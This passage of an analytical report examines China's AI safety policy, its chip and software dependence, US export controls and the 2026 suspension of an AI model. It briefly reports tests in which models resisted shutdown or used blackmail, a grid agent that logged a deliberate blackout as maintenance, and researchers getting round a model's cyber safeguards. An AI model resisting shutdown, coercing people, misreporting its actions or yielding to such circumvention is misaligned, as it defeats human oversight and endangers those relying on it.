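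Neither version is binding, but Chinese agencies can quickly turn such guidance into rules. TC260 drafted a plan for technical standards four months after the first version, and standards for labelling AI-generated content had taken effect by October 2025. Ten days after releasing the second version, TC260 invited organisations to help write a formal standard for grading risks.

### Plans that press for adoption

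The party leadership's October 2025 recommendations for the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026 to 2030) also address both dangers. The leadership called for extraordinary measures to achieve decisive breakthroughs in integrated circuits, basic software and several other fields. For AI's own risks, it asked for better laws, policies, rules for use and ethical standards. It used more forceful language for the technology goals, which specify products, than for the risk goals, which specify types of rules.

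In August 2025 the State Council issued the "AI Plus" policy, which adds a third aim of spreading AI through the whole economy. The policy supports work on AI chips and the software they need. It also calls for stronger safety capabilities and governance that can adapt quickly, in a passage that CAICT quotes. Only adoption has numerical targets. The State Council wants AI agents and new kinds of smart device to reach more than 70 percent penetration by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030. Officials who miss these targets will have a visible failure to explain, while weak testing may go unnoticed until something goes wrong.

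CAICT argues that safety and adoption are compatible because customers will not use AI they cannot trust. It describes a "safety kernel" inside a "development flywheel" and considers unsolved safety problems a serious obstacle to the benefits of AI. In its tests, language models produced false statements in more than 10 percent of their output, and models that also handle images or sound did so in more than 30 percent.

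CAICT also reports foreign research in which models resisted shutdown. OpenAI's o3 avoided being switched off in 7 of 100 trials, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 used blackmail 84 percent of the time when it faced shutdown in a test scenario. CAICT mentions supply chains too, but only as a source of software flaws like the one in Ollama, and it does not discuss the risk that a foreign government could cut off supplies.

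CAICT's commercial argument is strong for false statements, because a company whose chatbot keeps giving wrong answers will lose customers. It is weaker for rare disasters, because a product with a small chance of catastrophic failure may sell well for years, and each year without an accident makes spending on prevention look less necessary. Prevention is also harder because, as CAICT notes, large companies usually give AI safety to one business department, which struggles to coordinate the research, legal and technical teams whose help it needs.

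Some of the safeguards that CAICT describes work even if customers don't notice a fault. In new smart power plants and coal-chemical projects, energy companies require AI modules to detect abnormal operation and allow a return to a safe earlier state. In mines, a scheduling system must give the main reasons for its decisions, and those decisions are checked against a separate set of safety rules. A similar check could have caught the grid agent that recorded a deliberate blackout as maintenance, if someone had written a rule about when maintenance is allowed.

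### When the two aims conflict

Naming both dangers does not settle which to prioritize when a measure against one makes the other worse. The first three principles of the TC260 framework, for example, leave this open. The first gives equal emphasis to development and security, the second is to "prioritize the innovative development of AI", and the third makes preventing safety risks the "starting point and ultimate goal". A developer who wants to release a model early and a regulator who wants to delay it can therefore both quote the framework in support.

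Lu Chuanying of the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies calls safety and governance indispensable, and also decisive in the sense that they help a country win. Lu makes this case in *人工智能：一项战略性技术的应用及治理*, an essay on AI as a strategic technology that Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) posted on its website. Lu argues that a great power must always stay in the first rank of technology, and that badly handled safety problems would weaken confidence in AI's development.

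Lu attributes the fear that AI could destroy humanity partly to science fiction and the difficulty of understanding a complex technology. Lu also describes American controls on chips and a self-reinforcing advantage for whoever leads, but concludes that such dilemmas are no reason to halt development and that people should instead learn faster how to understand and govern AI. Lu recommends, in order, promoting development vigorously, strengthening safety supervision, and investing in governance so that development can proceed without worry. This order clearly puts development first, but it depends on governance keeping up, and Lu does not say what should happen if governance falls behind.

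Sheehan and Singer think that Beijing also gives more weight to the opportunities of development than to its risks, "in both rhetoric and practice". They add that the government's growing attention to technical detail may give substance to safety promises that had been mostly symbolic.

Political content is the main exception. Sheehan and Singer say control over sensitive content is the main reason for China's binding AI rules so far. Providers of generative AI services must complete a safety assessment and register with the authorities before launch, so the state does delay launches when it is concerned enough about a danger. It could use the same procedure to test whether a model deceives its operators or resists shutdown.

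The procedure already addresses supply to some extent. TC260 added a supply-chain assessment to its generative AI standard when it turned the October 2023 draft into the final *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024). Competition may weaken such requirements in practice. CSET, which translated both documents, doubts that officials can enforce the stricter parts of the later national standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation and SAC's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), because Chinese developers compete fiercely and replace their models quickly.

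A workable policy would need to cover cases where security of supply and safety conflict. For example, a power company might have to choose between a foreign AI system that has passed every safety test but could lose its updates in a political dispute, and a Chinese system that nobody can cut off but that failed one test. Equal emphasis on development and security does not help the company choose. A rule could require critical infrastructure to use domestic systems, but only after they pass the same tests as the best foreign ones, with human operators staying in charge until then. The company would have to wait for a system that met both requirements, so it would use AI later than it had planned, a delay that the targets in "AI Plus" discourage.

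## Chips and computing power: how far China still depends on others

The number of advanced chips Chinese developers can get partly determines how long a power company would have to wait for a safe Chinese system. Chips are also the strongest evidence for the control view. According to MERICS, Nvidia sold more than 1 million H20 chips in China in 2024, compared with 200,000 AI chips from Huawei.

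Chinese developers can use Chinese chips, import foreign ones, or rent time on foreign ones in another country, so a count of chips sold in China leaves out part of the supply. A foreign government can restrict each of these sources by denying Chinese factories the chipmaking machines they need, blocking exports of finished chips, or stopping data centres abroad from serving Chinese customers. The United States has done all three, though it began restricting data centres abroad in this way only in November 2026.

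### From design software to a working cluster

Wang, Gong and colleagues (2026) give a detailed Chinese diagnosis in *Security and Development of High-Density Computing Power in China*. Most of them work at Zhongguancun Laboratory in Beijing, and the Chinese Academy of Engineering funded the study. They use "high-density" computing to mean getting as much useful calculation as possible from a given amount of space, electricity and money. They think AI will need it because the cost and power demand of a cluster rise quickly as developers add chips.

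The paper identifies five challenges: an insecure supply chain, memory and connections that are reaching physical limits, incomplete software that relies on foreign tools, high power consumption, and cyberattacks. It puts the supply chain first. Its final revision dates from October 2025, so its comparisons describe that year.

Engineers use design software to arrange a chip's billions of transistors and check the layout before manufacturing begins. Three companies with large American operations dominate the market for this software. In May 2025 the US government told them to stop unlicensed sales to China, then lifted the restriction in July as part of a trade deal. Chinese companies such as Empyrean sell alternatives, but Wang and colleagues still count design software among China's weaknesses, as Gao and colleagues did in 2021. Wang's group proposes an open-source community for design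 tools and a shared platform where suppliers and universities can test a complete design process. Losing the foreign tools would probably hurt China most when factories adopt a new manufacturing process, because each process needs tools adapted to it.

The factory then needs machines to print, etch and inspect the chip. Only the Dutch company ASML makes extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest circuits, and it has never had permission to ship one to China. Deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use longer-wavelength light and print coarser lines. China has bought many of these abroad, and The Information reported in July 2026 that China had begun mass-producing its own. In 2018 the best Chinese lithography machine worked at 90 nanometres, so this looks like real progress, but how finely and reliably the new machines print matters more than how many China makes.

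According to American Affairs, a US policy journal, two groups of Chinese toolmakers compete for funding and influence. Huawei leads one group, which includes thousands of affiliated companies. The traditional equipment firms make up the other. Competition may produce solutions that a single group would miss, but the two groups may also pay for the same work twice, as Cai Cuihong feared.

Chinese suppliers are also working on materials. Ma (2026), in *External challenges catalyzing semiconductor supply chain self-sufficiency*, reports "significant progress" in China's potential to produce photoresist, one of the imports on the 2018 list of 35 technologies. Turning that potential into regular supply takes time, because a bad batch of photoresist can ruin many wafers (the silicon discs on which factories make chips), so chipmakers test a new supplier at length before they switch.

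Chinese factories can partly make up for the lack of EUV machines by exposing the same layer several times with DUV light. SMIC did this for the processor in a phone that Huawei released in 2023. Klement (2026) points out in *The impact of the US-China chip ban on third parties* that the phone appeared only 11 months after the American controls that should have prevented it.

But every extra exposure takes time and can introduce errors. If half the chips on a wafer fail, the factory needs twice as many wafers for the same output. AI chips are also much larger than phone chips, so each one is more likely to contain a defect. The phone therefore showed that China could make a 7-nanometre chip, but not that it could make millions of AI processors at a reasonable cost. Huawei has been trying to move towards that. According to a February analysis cited in *The Chip War with China Is Failing* (Khalid,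 2026), it was building factories in Shenzhen for commercial-scale production at 7 nanometres, possibly within the year.

### Memory, packaging and connections

A fast processor is little use if it has to wait for data, so AI chips sit beside high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that can deliver large amounts of data at once. Two South Korean companies and one American company make nearly all HBM, and the United States has restricted its sale to China since December 2024.

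China's main substitute for foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM) comes from ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT). Wang and colleagues report that CXMT had mastered HBM2 while the American company Micron was making HBM3e, several steps ahead. They want Chinese industry to move from HBM2e to HBM3, which would still leave it behind what Micron already sells.

China does better in flash memory, which stores data when the power is off. Wang and colleagues cite a laboratory that took apart a flash chip from the Chinese company YMTC and found that it held more data per square millimetre than any other on sale. But flash is much too slow to replace HBM, the kind of memory that AI processors need most, so this lead does not ease China's HBM shortage.

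The shortage affects some uses more than others. A model can do many calculations at once when it processes a question, so processor speed matters most at that stage. It then generates the answer one fragment of a word at a time and has to fetch stored data for each, so memory matters more. This explains why Nvidia's H20 chip sold well in China. To meet American export rules, Nvidia had greatly reduced the chip's calculating speed but left it with fast memory, so it was poor for training large models but good for answering users.

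The factory next has to join the processor and the memory. The leading method, TSMC's CoWoS, mounts them side by side on a thin layer of silicon that carries signals between them. Engineers call this 2.5-dimensional packaging, while 3-dimensional designs stack the chips. A Chinese company that cannot use TSMC has to use Chinese packaging firms. Global Times reports that the export controls China drafted in October 2026 cover design technology for both 2.5- and 3-dimensional AI chips. Beijing evidently thinks Chinese companies have knowledge in this area worth keeping from foreigners, but the controls don't show how much those companies can produce.

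Finally, thousands of chips have to work together. Developers split a large model across them, and if the connections are slow, expensive processors sit idle. Nvidia owns two of the leading connection technologies, NVLink and InfiniBand, and Wang and colleagues think China is well behind. Yet Chinese products are most visible at this step. In 2025 Huawei introduced a system that links 384 of its Ascend chips, Alibaba showed a server design that supports 144, and Baidu announced a cabinet that holds 64. Another cabinet, the Shanghai Cube, holds 128 processors and uses only Chinese hardware and software.

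Wang and colleagues hope that good connections will make up for weaker chips. They mention an experiment in which the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the telephone company China Unicom linked distant computing centres to train a model with about 100 billion parameters. If a Chinese chip did a third as much work as a foreign one using the same amount of electricity, three Chinese chips with perfect connections would match one foreign chip, but they would use three times the power and need three processors' worth of factory capacity and memory. Better connections thus allow China to use more chips but increase its need for HBM and advanced manufacturing, where it is weakest.

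Electricity is less of a problem nationally. Renewables supplied 35 percent of China's power in 2024, and China can keep adding solar panels and batteries that it makes itself. But much of this power comes from the west, and a data centre puts a heavy load on one part of the grid. A single cabinet of Nvidia's GB200 chips can draw 120 kilowatts. Wang and colleagues recommend building solar, wind and storage plants near western computing centres, and studying subsidies for the centres' electricity.

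*Development of Artificial Intelligence Chips in China* (2025), a study in the same engineering journal, adds causes that have less to do with foreign governments. Chinese AI chips fall short in performance and technology as well as supply, and companies need years and a lot of money to develop new ones. The study therefore recommends stable financing, which state chip funds partly provide, along with better training and ways to keep skilled engineers. It also recommends that the industry expand abroad. Removing every export control would not give China experienced chip designers, and it might make it harder for Chinese chip companies to win the customers they need to pay for new designs.

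### What China may buy

The United States no longer refuses all advanced AI chips to China. Until January 2026 it presumed that it would reject applications to export Nvidia's H200, a much more powerful chip than the H20. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* explains that since 15 January officials have decided case by case. The main conditions, from the Bureau of Industry and Security and ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*, are:

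- The chips exported may have at most half the total computing performance of those shipped to customers in the United States.
- They may not go to military, intelligence or weapons users.
- The buyer must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely, and the exporter must list remote users from China and several other countries.
- An independent laboratory must test every shipment before it leaves the United States.

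Washington still bars sales of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips to China. Its policy therefore lets China buy substantial computing power but keeps the country a generation behind, and Washington can tighten the terms at any time.

Beijing also restricts imports of American chips. Tom's Hardware's *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3* reports that Moonshot got around Chinese import controls as well as American export controls. *Recursive Self-Denial* (December 2026), from the American research firm Rhodium Group, describes Beijing as trying to forgo American chips to drive self-reliance. An American export licence therefore does not guarantee that a Chinese company can buy the chips.

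Limiting chip imports makes sense if Chinese chipmakers need customers to improve, as SMIC did when Huawei turned to it. But the limits force AI developers to use weaker chips or look for computing power elsewhere, so a policy meant to reduce a future danger also causes part of the present shortage.

### What China may rent

Until November 2026, Chinese developers could avoid many of these restrictions by renting chips abroad. As Hogan Lovells' *BIS's New Enforcement Guidance Clarifies License Requirement* explains, the US Bureau of Industry and Security confirmed in May 2026 that a company headquartered in China needed a licence for advanced chips wherever it was located. A Chinese company could not, for example, fill its own data centre in Thailand with Blackwell chips without a licence. But a Chinese developer could often use such chips over the internet, in a data centre owned by a company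 from another country.

Moonshot's Kimi K3 shows how much this could achieve. MLex's *Chinese AI startup Moonshot eyes domestic chips as computing shortage deepens* (2026) reports that the company was already so short of computing power in February 2026 that it publicly asked more providers for help. It was also trying to adapt its systems to Chinese chips. But OODA Loop's *Moonshot AI Plans Larger Model Despite US Chip Restrictions*, citing three people familiar with the matter, says Moonshot trained K3 on Nvidia chips, including Blackwells. Michael Kratsios, a White House official, said Moonshot had used a data centre in Thailand and had also acquired servers with Blackwell chips, which would be illegal.

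K3 is therefore weaker evidence of Chinese independence than it looks, though Cai Cuihong cited it as proof that chip restrictions had not held Chinese models back. If these reports are right, the restrictions left a gap that gave Moonshot access to some of the best American chips. Running K3 also takes many chips. Moonshot recommends at least 64 H20s, and Tom's Hardware reports that the company soon ran out of capacity and put new subscribers on a waiting list.

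The Bureau of Industry and Security closed much of this gap with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) gives the reason: data centres in other countries should not help customers get around limits on shipments. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI in general. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) sets out the main changes:

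- Advanced chips need a licence if a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to a company with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China.
- Exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, with an exception for qualifying American companies there.
- Foreign factories have fewer ways to show that an advanced chip they make for an unapproved designer is not a restricted one.

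The last change affects Chinese chips as well as American ones, because it makes foreign factories harder for Chinese designers to use. Washington has thus made both imported computing power and one of its alternatives scarcer.

*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a November 2026 article in The Business Times, cites unnamed sources who say Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses all overseas access to chips. The company has been seeking more Blackwell chips for its next model, K4. This is only the company's expectation, but it gives a rough estimate of the gradual harm that losing chips would do.

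### The H20 and the fear of a hidden door

In July 2025 Chinese officials raised a different worry about American chips, that they might contain "backdoors", or hidden ways around a system's normal protections. On 31 July, just after Washington had agreed to let Nvidia resume sales of its H20 chip, China's internet regulator summoned the company to explain alleged backdoors in the chip. The regulator cited proposals in the United States to put location tracking in exported chips, and claims that Nvidia could already track its chips and shut them down remotely.

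Nvidia denied this, saying its chips had no backdoors for remote access or control. Its chief security officer later argued that adding one would give hackers a weakness to exploit. Wang and colleagues mention the H20 affair as an example of China's lack of control over foreign hardware, but give no technical evidence of a backdoor. They also cite the American proposals for location tracking, which made the suspicion easier to believe. Location tracking alone would not necessarily let anyone read a chip's data or turn it off, but the chip would still be doing something for a foreign government that its owner had not requested.

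A backdoor and a supply cut would endanger China in different ways:

| | Supply cut | Backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| What it affects | Chips that China has not yet received | Chips already at work in China |
| Who knows about it | Everyone, usually at once | Perhaps only the attacker |
| Likely harm | Slower progress and higher costs | Stolen data, altered results or a sudden shutdown |
| What buying extra chips in advance does | Gives China more time | Puts more suspect chips in its data centres |
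| Other protection | Several suppliers, and factories at home | Inspection, and keeping important systems off the internet |

Domestic chips could help with both dangers, but they would not remove every weakness. In January 2025, Nvidia confirmed seven security flaws affecting its processors, some of which could let attackers run their own code or steal information. Accidental flaws like these can do the same damage as a deliberate backdoor, and Chinese chips can have them too. A new chip with few users may also have flaws that nobody has looked for yet.

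Wang and colleagues want China's finance, energy and defence sectors to use processors based on RISC-V, an open design standard, or LoongArch, a Chinese one. They overstate the benefit when they say this would prevent backdoors at the root, because someone could still add one during design or manufacturing. For foreign chips that China can't yet replace, they want strict tests of design, production and assembly. Such tests would work only if Nvidia revealed a great deal, and it might refuse. The United States requires a laboratory to examine every H200 shipment before export, but this is unlikely to reassure Chinese buyers because it gives another party access to the chips.

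### Whether controls sped up substitution

Many writers now argue that American controls have helped China replace foreign technology. TechRadar's *US export controls actually helped China iron out tech supply chain 'chokepoints'* (September 2026) makes this claim using data from the investment bank Morgan Stanley, taken from the South China Morning Post. Morgan Stanley examined 229 companies that went public on Shanghai's STAR Market, a stock exchange for technology companies, between 2022 and 2026, and judged which of them worked on technologies for which China depends on others.

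In 2022, fewer than one in ten of the new companies did so. In 2026, about one in five did (21 companies), and 19 of these were closely tied to the chip supply chain. The share in Morgan Stanley's broader category, companies that contribute to self-sufficiency in some way, rose from 41 percent to about 60 percent.

These figures show where investors put their money, not whether the companies' products replaced any imports. A company can sell shares years before it has a competitive product. The figures also cannot separate the effect of American controls from that of Chinese policy, because the Chinese authorities influence which companies reach the market. Yang and Osawa report in *Moonshot AI and Other Chinese Firms Weigh Corporate Overhaul* that the securities regulator had signalled it was less likely to approve share sales by Chinese companies incorporated abroad. If officials also favour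 companies that work on chokepoints, the share of such companies will rise regardless of American policy. TechRadar goes furthest beyond the data in suggesting that China might no longer need American hardware even if the restrictions ended immediately. Moonshot's search for more Blackwell chips suggests that China still needs it.

Trade figures also don't isolate the effect of American export restrictions. Klement, citing a European Commission study, reports that American chip exports to China fell by 22 to 36 percent after the restrictions began in 2020, while China's share of the world semiconductor industry rose by 18 percent between 2017 and 2023. That rise is measured from three years before the restrictions, and it includes ordinary chips for cars and appliances, whose production China was already expanding. Klement also notes that other countries sold China much of what American companies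 had stopped selling it.

China can replace an American supplier and still depend on a foreign one. In August 2026 the US-China Business Council, which represents American companies that trade with China, surveyed its members about delays in export licences. *America's China Licensing Regime Now Helps Beijing* (Khalid, 2026) reports that 82 percent of those affected said a Chinese or other non-American company was ready to take the order. These companies want faster licences, so they have a reason to stress the sales they may lose. If the rival supplier is Japanese or German, China still depends on foreign technology, though relying on several countries is safer than relying on one.

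Export controls changed what Chinese customers do, as when Huawei turned to SMIC, and this is the best evidence that they sped up substitution. *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how public investment, government purchasing rules and fear of losing supplies now push buyers toward Chinese suppliers. Local equipment makers have gained market share, and more customers use Chinese AI processors. The controls probably sped this up, but it is impossible to say by how much, because Beijing increased its own support over the same period.

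Selling China more chips may not reverse the change. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) concludes that H200 sales help Chinese companies train advanced models for now, but do not appear to be weakening China's effort to build its own AI stack. This was an early judgement, published in February, only weeks after the new policy began, but it fits Beijing's later behaviour. Leaders who expect Washington to change its policy again have good reason to keep paying for domestic chips even while better ones are available.

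Nvidia argued for years that sales would keep China dependent on American technology. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The Ring of Global Compute and the Limits of Chip Export Controls* (2026) describes how Jensen Huang, its chief executive until he resigned on 12 November, cultivated ties with Washington, Taipei and Beijing to keep selling processors to China. If the openness view is right, a company with so much to lose would resist further restrictions, and Nvidia did. Rhodium Group cites reports that the US Commerce Department paused an investigation of Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of supplying American computing power to Chinese customers, after Nvidia's top lawyer contacted officials. But the remote-access rule took effect a week after Huang resigned, and the department put Megaspeed on the Entity List soon afterwards. Nvidia's interest in China seems to have delayed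 restrictions but not prevented them.

### How large the gap may become

Export controls can speed up Chinese chip production and still leave China further behind if they remove foreign computing power faster than Chinese factories can replace it. Wessner (2026), in *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition*, concludes that controls can delay China but cannot secure a lasting American lead. Rhodium Group has tried to estimate the size of the delay by comparing all the AI computing power installed in the United States with all that is available to Chinese companies.

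In one of Rhodium's scenarios, Washington lets Chinese companies rent computing power through large American cloud providers, and the American advantage peaks at seven times China's supply in 2027. In the other, it strictly enforces the limits on renting and smuggling and withdraws the H200 licences, which doubles the advantage in 2027 from six times to twelve. What happens after that depends heavily on Chinese factories:

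| American advantage in 2030 | Chinese chip production grows slowly | Chinese chip production grows quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Washington allows supervised renting | 5 times | 3 times |
| Washington enforces strict controls | 17 times | 5 times |

These are projections, and a wrong assumption about factory output or smuggling could change them substantially. Still, they help explain why Beijing keeps investing in chips whatever Washington offers. If Chinese companies can rent American computing power, strong domestic production narrows the gap only from five times to three. If Washington cuts them off, the same production narrows the gap from seventeen times to five. Domestic chips therefore work like insurance that China pays for every year and that helps most if it loses access to American computing power.

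Rhodium thinks the most likely American policy lies somewhere between the two scenarios, because Washington fears Chinese retaliation and the White House is divided. Chinese planners therefore have to decide how much to prepare for a cut-off without knowing how severe it will be. Even in the best of the four cases for China, its companies would have about a third as much computing power in 2030 as the United States.

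## Frameworks, models and talent: what can be withheld

A government can keep chips out of China by stopping shipments. Software frameworks, AI models and researchers differ greatly in how easily a foreign state can withhold them. Anyone can copy a published framework, and researchers largely decide for themselves where to work, but the owner of a rented model can switch it off within hours. Writers who hold the control view often discuss all three as if a foreign state could cut them off as easily as chips.

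### Licensed software and published code

China's best-known loss of foreign software came in June 2020, when the American company MathWorks ended two Chinese universities' access to MATLAB, a program that engineers use for calculations and simulations. The US government had already put both universities, Harbin Engineering University and Harbin Institute of Technology, a leading engineering university, on the Entity List. The universities had only a licence to use MATLAB, which MathWorks could cancel, and they did not have the source code.

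The case is a good precedent for other licensed programs, including chip-design software, but a poor one for PyTorch and TensorFlow, the two leading frameworks for building AI models. Their developers publish the source code under licences that let anyone copy, change and redistribute it, and American export rules generally do not apply to software published this way. MERICS therefore thinks Washington probably can't keep China from using the frameworks.

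In the 1990s the United States classified strong encryption software as a munition and restricted its export. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) write in *Sovereign by necessity?* that the knowledge spread anyway through academic papers and open-source programs, and that Washington had dropped most of the restrictions by 2000.

Programmers still have to update a framework regularly to fix security faults and support new chips. Many do this on GitHub, an American website where people store code and propose changes to one another's projects. In 2019 GitHub restricted accounts in Iran to comply with US sanctions, and it restored full service only in 2021, under a US government licence. Chinese developers made up about 9 percent of GitHub's users in 2024, so a similar restriction on China would affect many people.

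China's industry ministry has backed Gitee, a domestic alternative to GitHub, since 2020. Gitee loads faster in China, but MERICS found that many developers still preferred GitHub because they could work with foreigners there. If they lost access to GitHub, they could move their code to Gitee, but the foreigners who review it and report bugs might not switch.

| Software | What a foreign company or government could stop | What Chinese users would keep |
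|---|---|---|
| Published frameworks, such as PyTorch | Chinese participation in the project, but not easily the use of its code | Every version they had copied, and the right to change it |
| Hosting sites, such as GitHub | Accounts, discussion and joint work with foreigners | Their copies of the code |
| Licensed programs, such as MATLAB | Lawful use of the program, sometimes at once | Their own files, if another program can read them |
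| Nvidia's CUDA | Updates, technical help and the new chips it runs on | Installed copies and the Nvidia chips they already own |

Beijing has also cut Chinese developers off from foreign sites. It banned Hugging Face, the main international site for sharing AI models. Alibaba now runs a similar site called ModelScope.

Open code can also harm its users even when it is freely available. *Software Supply Chain Security in the Global AI Technology Competition*, a Chinese article on cyberattacks against DeepSeek since January 2025, examines how attackers use malicious software packages. It calls supply-chain security a key to national security in the age of AI. Moving every package to a Chinese website would protect developers from a foreign cut-off, but someone would still have to check the packages for malicious code.

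### Why CUDA is harder to replace

A lower layer of software turns the framework's general commands into instructions for a particular chip. When a developer tells PyTorch to multiply two large tables of numbers, CUDA supplies the code that does this efficiently on an Nvidia processor. Nvidia owns CUDA and makes it only for its own chips. Developers have written most AI models with CUDA, which includes ready-made solutions to many common programming problems.

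If Nvidia stopped supplying CUDA to China tomorrow, the installed copies would keep working. The danger would be greater if a chip embargo accompanied the cutoff. A company that can no longer buy Nvidia processors has to find others and then adapt years of software to them. CUDA therefore makes losing Nvidia's chips more damaging, even if CUDA remains available.

Chinese chip companies have tried two ways around this. One is Moore Threads' compatibility layer, which lets customers run CUDA programs on its chips without rewriting them. This saves work at first, but Moore Threads has to keep adjusting the layer as Nvidia updates CUDA. MERICS expects that such a layer will always be less efficient than equally good software written for the chip.

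Huawei wrote its own alternative to CUDA, called CANN, for its Ascend chips. In 2025 MERICS reported that Ascend chips still crashed often and unpredictably, and that developers were reluctant to move their models to CANN. A model that ran on one Ascend chip might also need significant changes to run on the next, so a company that had already adapted its models to leave CUDA could have to adapt them again. Huawei announced in August 2025 that it would publish CANN's source code. That allows outside programmers to fix faults, though they need a reason to do the work.

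China also has its own frameworks. Baidu published PaddlePaddle in 2016, and it is used fairly widely in Chinese industry, partly because it comes with trained models for common factory tasks. Huawei published MindSpore in 2020. It runs on Ascend chips and on ordinary processors, but MERICS found little use of it beyond Huawei's own models and some early industrial projects.

MERICS based this partly on a 2025 search of Gitee, which returned 684 results for MindSpore and more than 10,000 each for the American frameworks PyTorch and TensorFlow. The count is crude, because a student's abandoned exercise counts as much as a bank's main system, and it may have changed since. But Huawei had moved MindSpore's development to Gitee, so if anything the search should have favoured MindSpore.

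Huawei also supports the frameworks developers already use. It joined the PyTorch Foundation, which oversees PyTorch, in 2023, and it writes extensions that let PyTorch and TensorFlow run on its Ascend chips. This probably does more for China's security than persuading everyone to adopt MindSpore, Huawei's own framework. A developer who runs PyTorch on an Ascend chip still relies on foreign software, but that software is very hard to withdraw, and the developer no longer needs an Nvidia processor, which is much easier to withhold. If the foundation ever had to exclude Huawei, the company could maintain its own version of the code, though this would take resources.

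A simple count of foreign products would nevertheless rank PyTorch, like the steel balls in ballpoint pens, as a serious dependency.

### Models that run on someone else's computers

A developer that sells access to its model can refuse customers from a particular country. In June 2024, OpenAI told developers in China that it would block their access to its API from 9 July. Zhipu AI (now Z.AI), Baidu and Alibaba quickly offered to move OpenAI's customers to their own models.

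Anthropic, another American developer, did not offer its Claude models in China either. In September 2025 it also barred companies more than half owned by firms based in China, wherever they operated. A Chinese company could no longer get access through a subsidiary in Singapore, for example.

These decisions affected the Chinese public less than it might seem. MERICS notes that China banned the leading Western models soon after their release, which left Chinese developers without foreign competitors at home. Programmers and companies that had been using American models despite restrictions on both sides lost the most.

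In both cases a company chose its customers, but in June 2026 the US government restricted who could use Anthropic's most capable model. Anthropic had released two versions on 9 June: Fable 5, for general use, and Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of organisations for cyber defence. Three days later, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government ordered the company to deny both models to every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone.

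According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government had learned that researchers at Amazon could get round Fable 5's safeguards and make it identify software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks this technique more than 99 percent of the time. On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

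Graylin and Rosenwasser note in the online journal Lawfare that the United States had never before applied export controls to an AI model instead of the chips that train it. A January 2025 rule would have controlled the weights of the most advanced closed models, those trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, but the Trump administration cancelled it that May, before its main obligations took effect. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that the 2026 order went further by treating a foreigner's use of American software over the internet as an export, which the US government had not generally done.

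China already lacked official access to Claude, so the order had little direct effect there. It shocked America's allies more, because their businesses lost a working product without notice. The French president warned that European governments could not build on models that might disappear overnight. For Chinese supporters of self-reliance, the order is still the best evidence so far that a foreign government can cut off access to models as well as chips, and much faster. They had usually cited the ban on ZTE, which affected deliveries over weeks and months.

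The particular ability that Washington withheld was less scarce. When Anthropic repeated the test, several weaker models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities and produced the same demonstration. Anthropic had an interest in showing the order was unnecessary, but if its result is right, the order kept foreigners from using an American model for something a Chinese model could already do.

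Chinese state media made little of the episode. Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026) gave the dates and the company's explanation in a few neutral paragraphs and drew no lesson for China. Shortly before the order, a participant in unofficial U.S.-China talks said in Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* that Chinese policymakers and companies were most concerned about American chip restrictions, and then about China's own rules on registering models and controlling their content.

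Access could tighten again. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called Anthropic's settlement with the administration a "fragile truce". The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations reports that lawmakers and regulators were still considering export controls and licensing for the most powerful models after the order ended. Tech Policy Press' *How the US and China Can Step Back From the Battle* describes the American system as de facto licensing. It attributes this partly to a suspicion that people in China could use American models to attack US critical infrastructure.

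### What China would lose without American models

A British and American government assessment in July 2026, summarised by Woodward and Rogoyski, gives some idea of the gap, at least in cybersecurity. It tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 on a simulated company network that an attacker has to cross in 32 steps, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the leading American models reached 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, compared with six or seven times for the strongest closed models.

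Defenders can use the same skills to find weaknesses before attackers do, so access to the American models would help Chinese security teams. But the assessors had turned off the models' safeguards to measure their full ability, and an ordinary customer gets a model that refuses many of these tasks. Chinese companies therefore lose less by being unable to rent such a model than the test scores suggest. The scores do not overstate the danger from an attacker who has an unrestricted version.

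Once a model has been released for download, nobody can recall the copies. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can then work only at certain other chokepoints. The Chinese companies Baichuan and 01.AI both based early models on the design of Llama, which the US government could not have withdrawn once the American company Meta had published it.

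Meta could stop publishing new models, but that would no longer hurt China much. Woodward and Rogoyski write that American companies pioneered open-weight models and that Chinese companies such as Moonshot and Alibaba now lead. Other countries depend on China for these models.

The developer of an open-weight model usually keeps the training data and code, so outsiders can adapt the model but cannot rebuild it or check what it learned from. If Chinese companies depended on foreign weights, they could keep using the versions they had downloaded without needing permission, but they might be unable to develop their successors. Chinese companies that train their own models have mostly solved this problem.

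### Learning from a rival's answers

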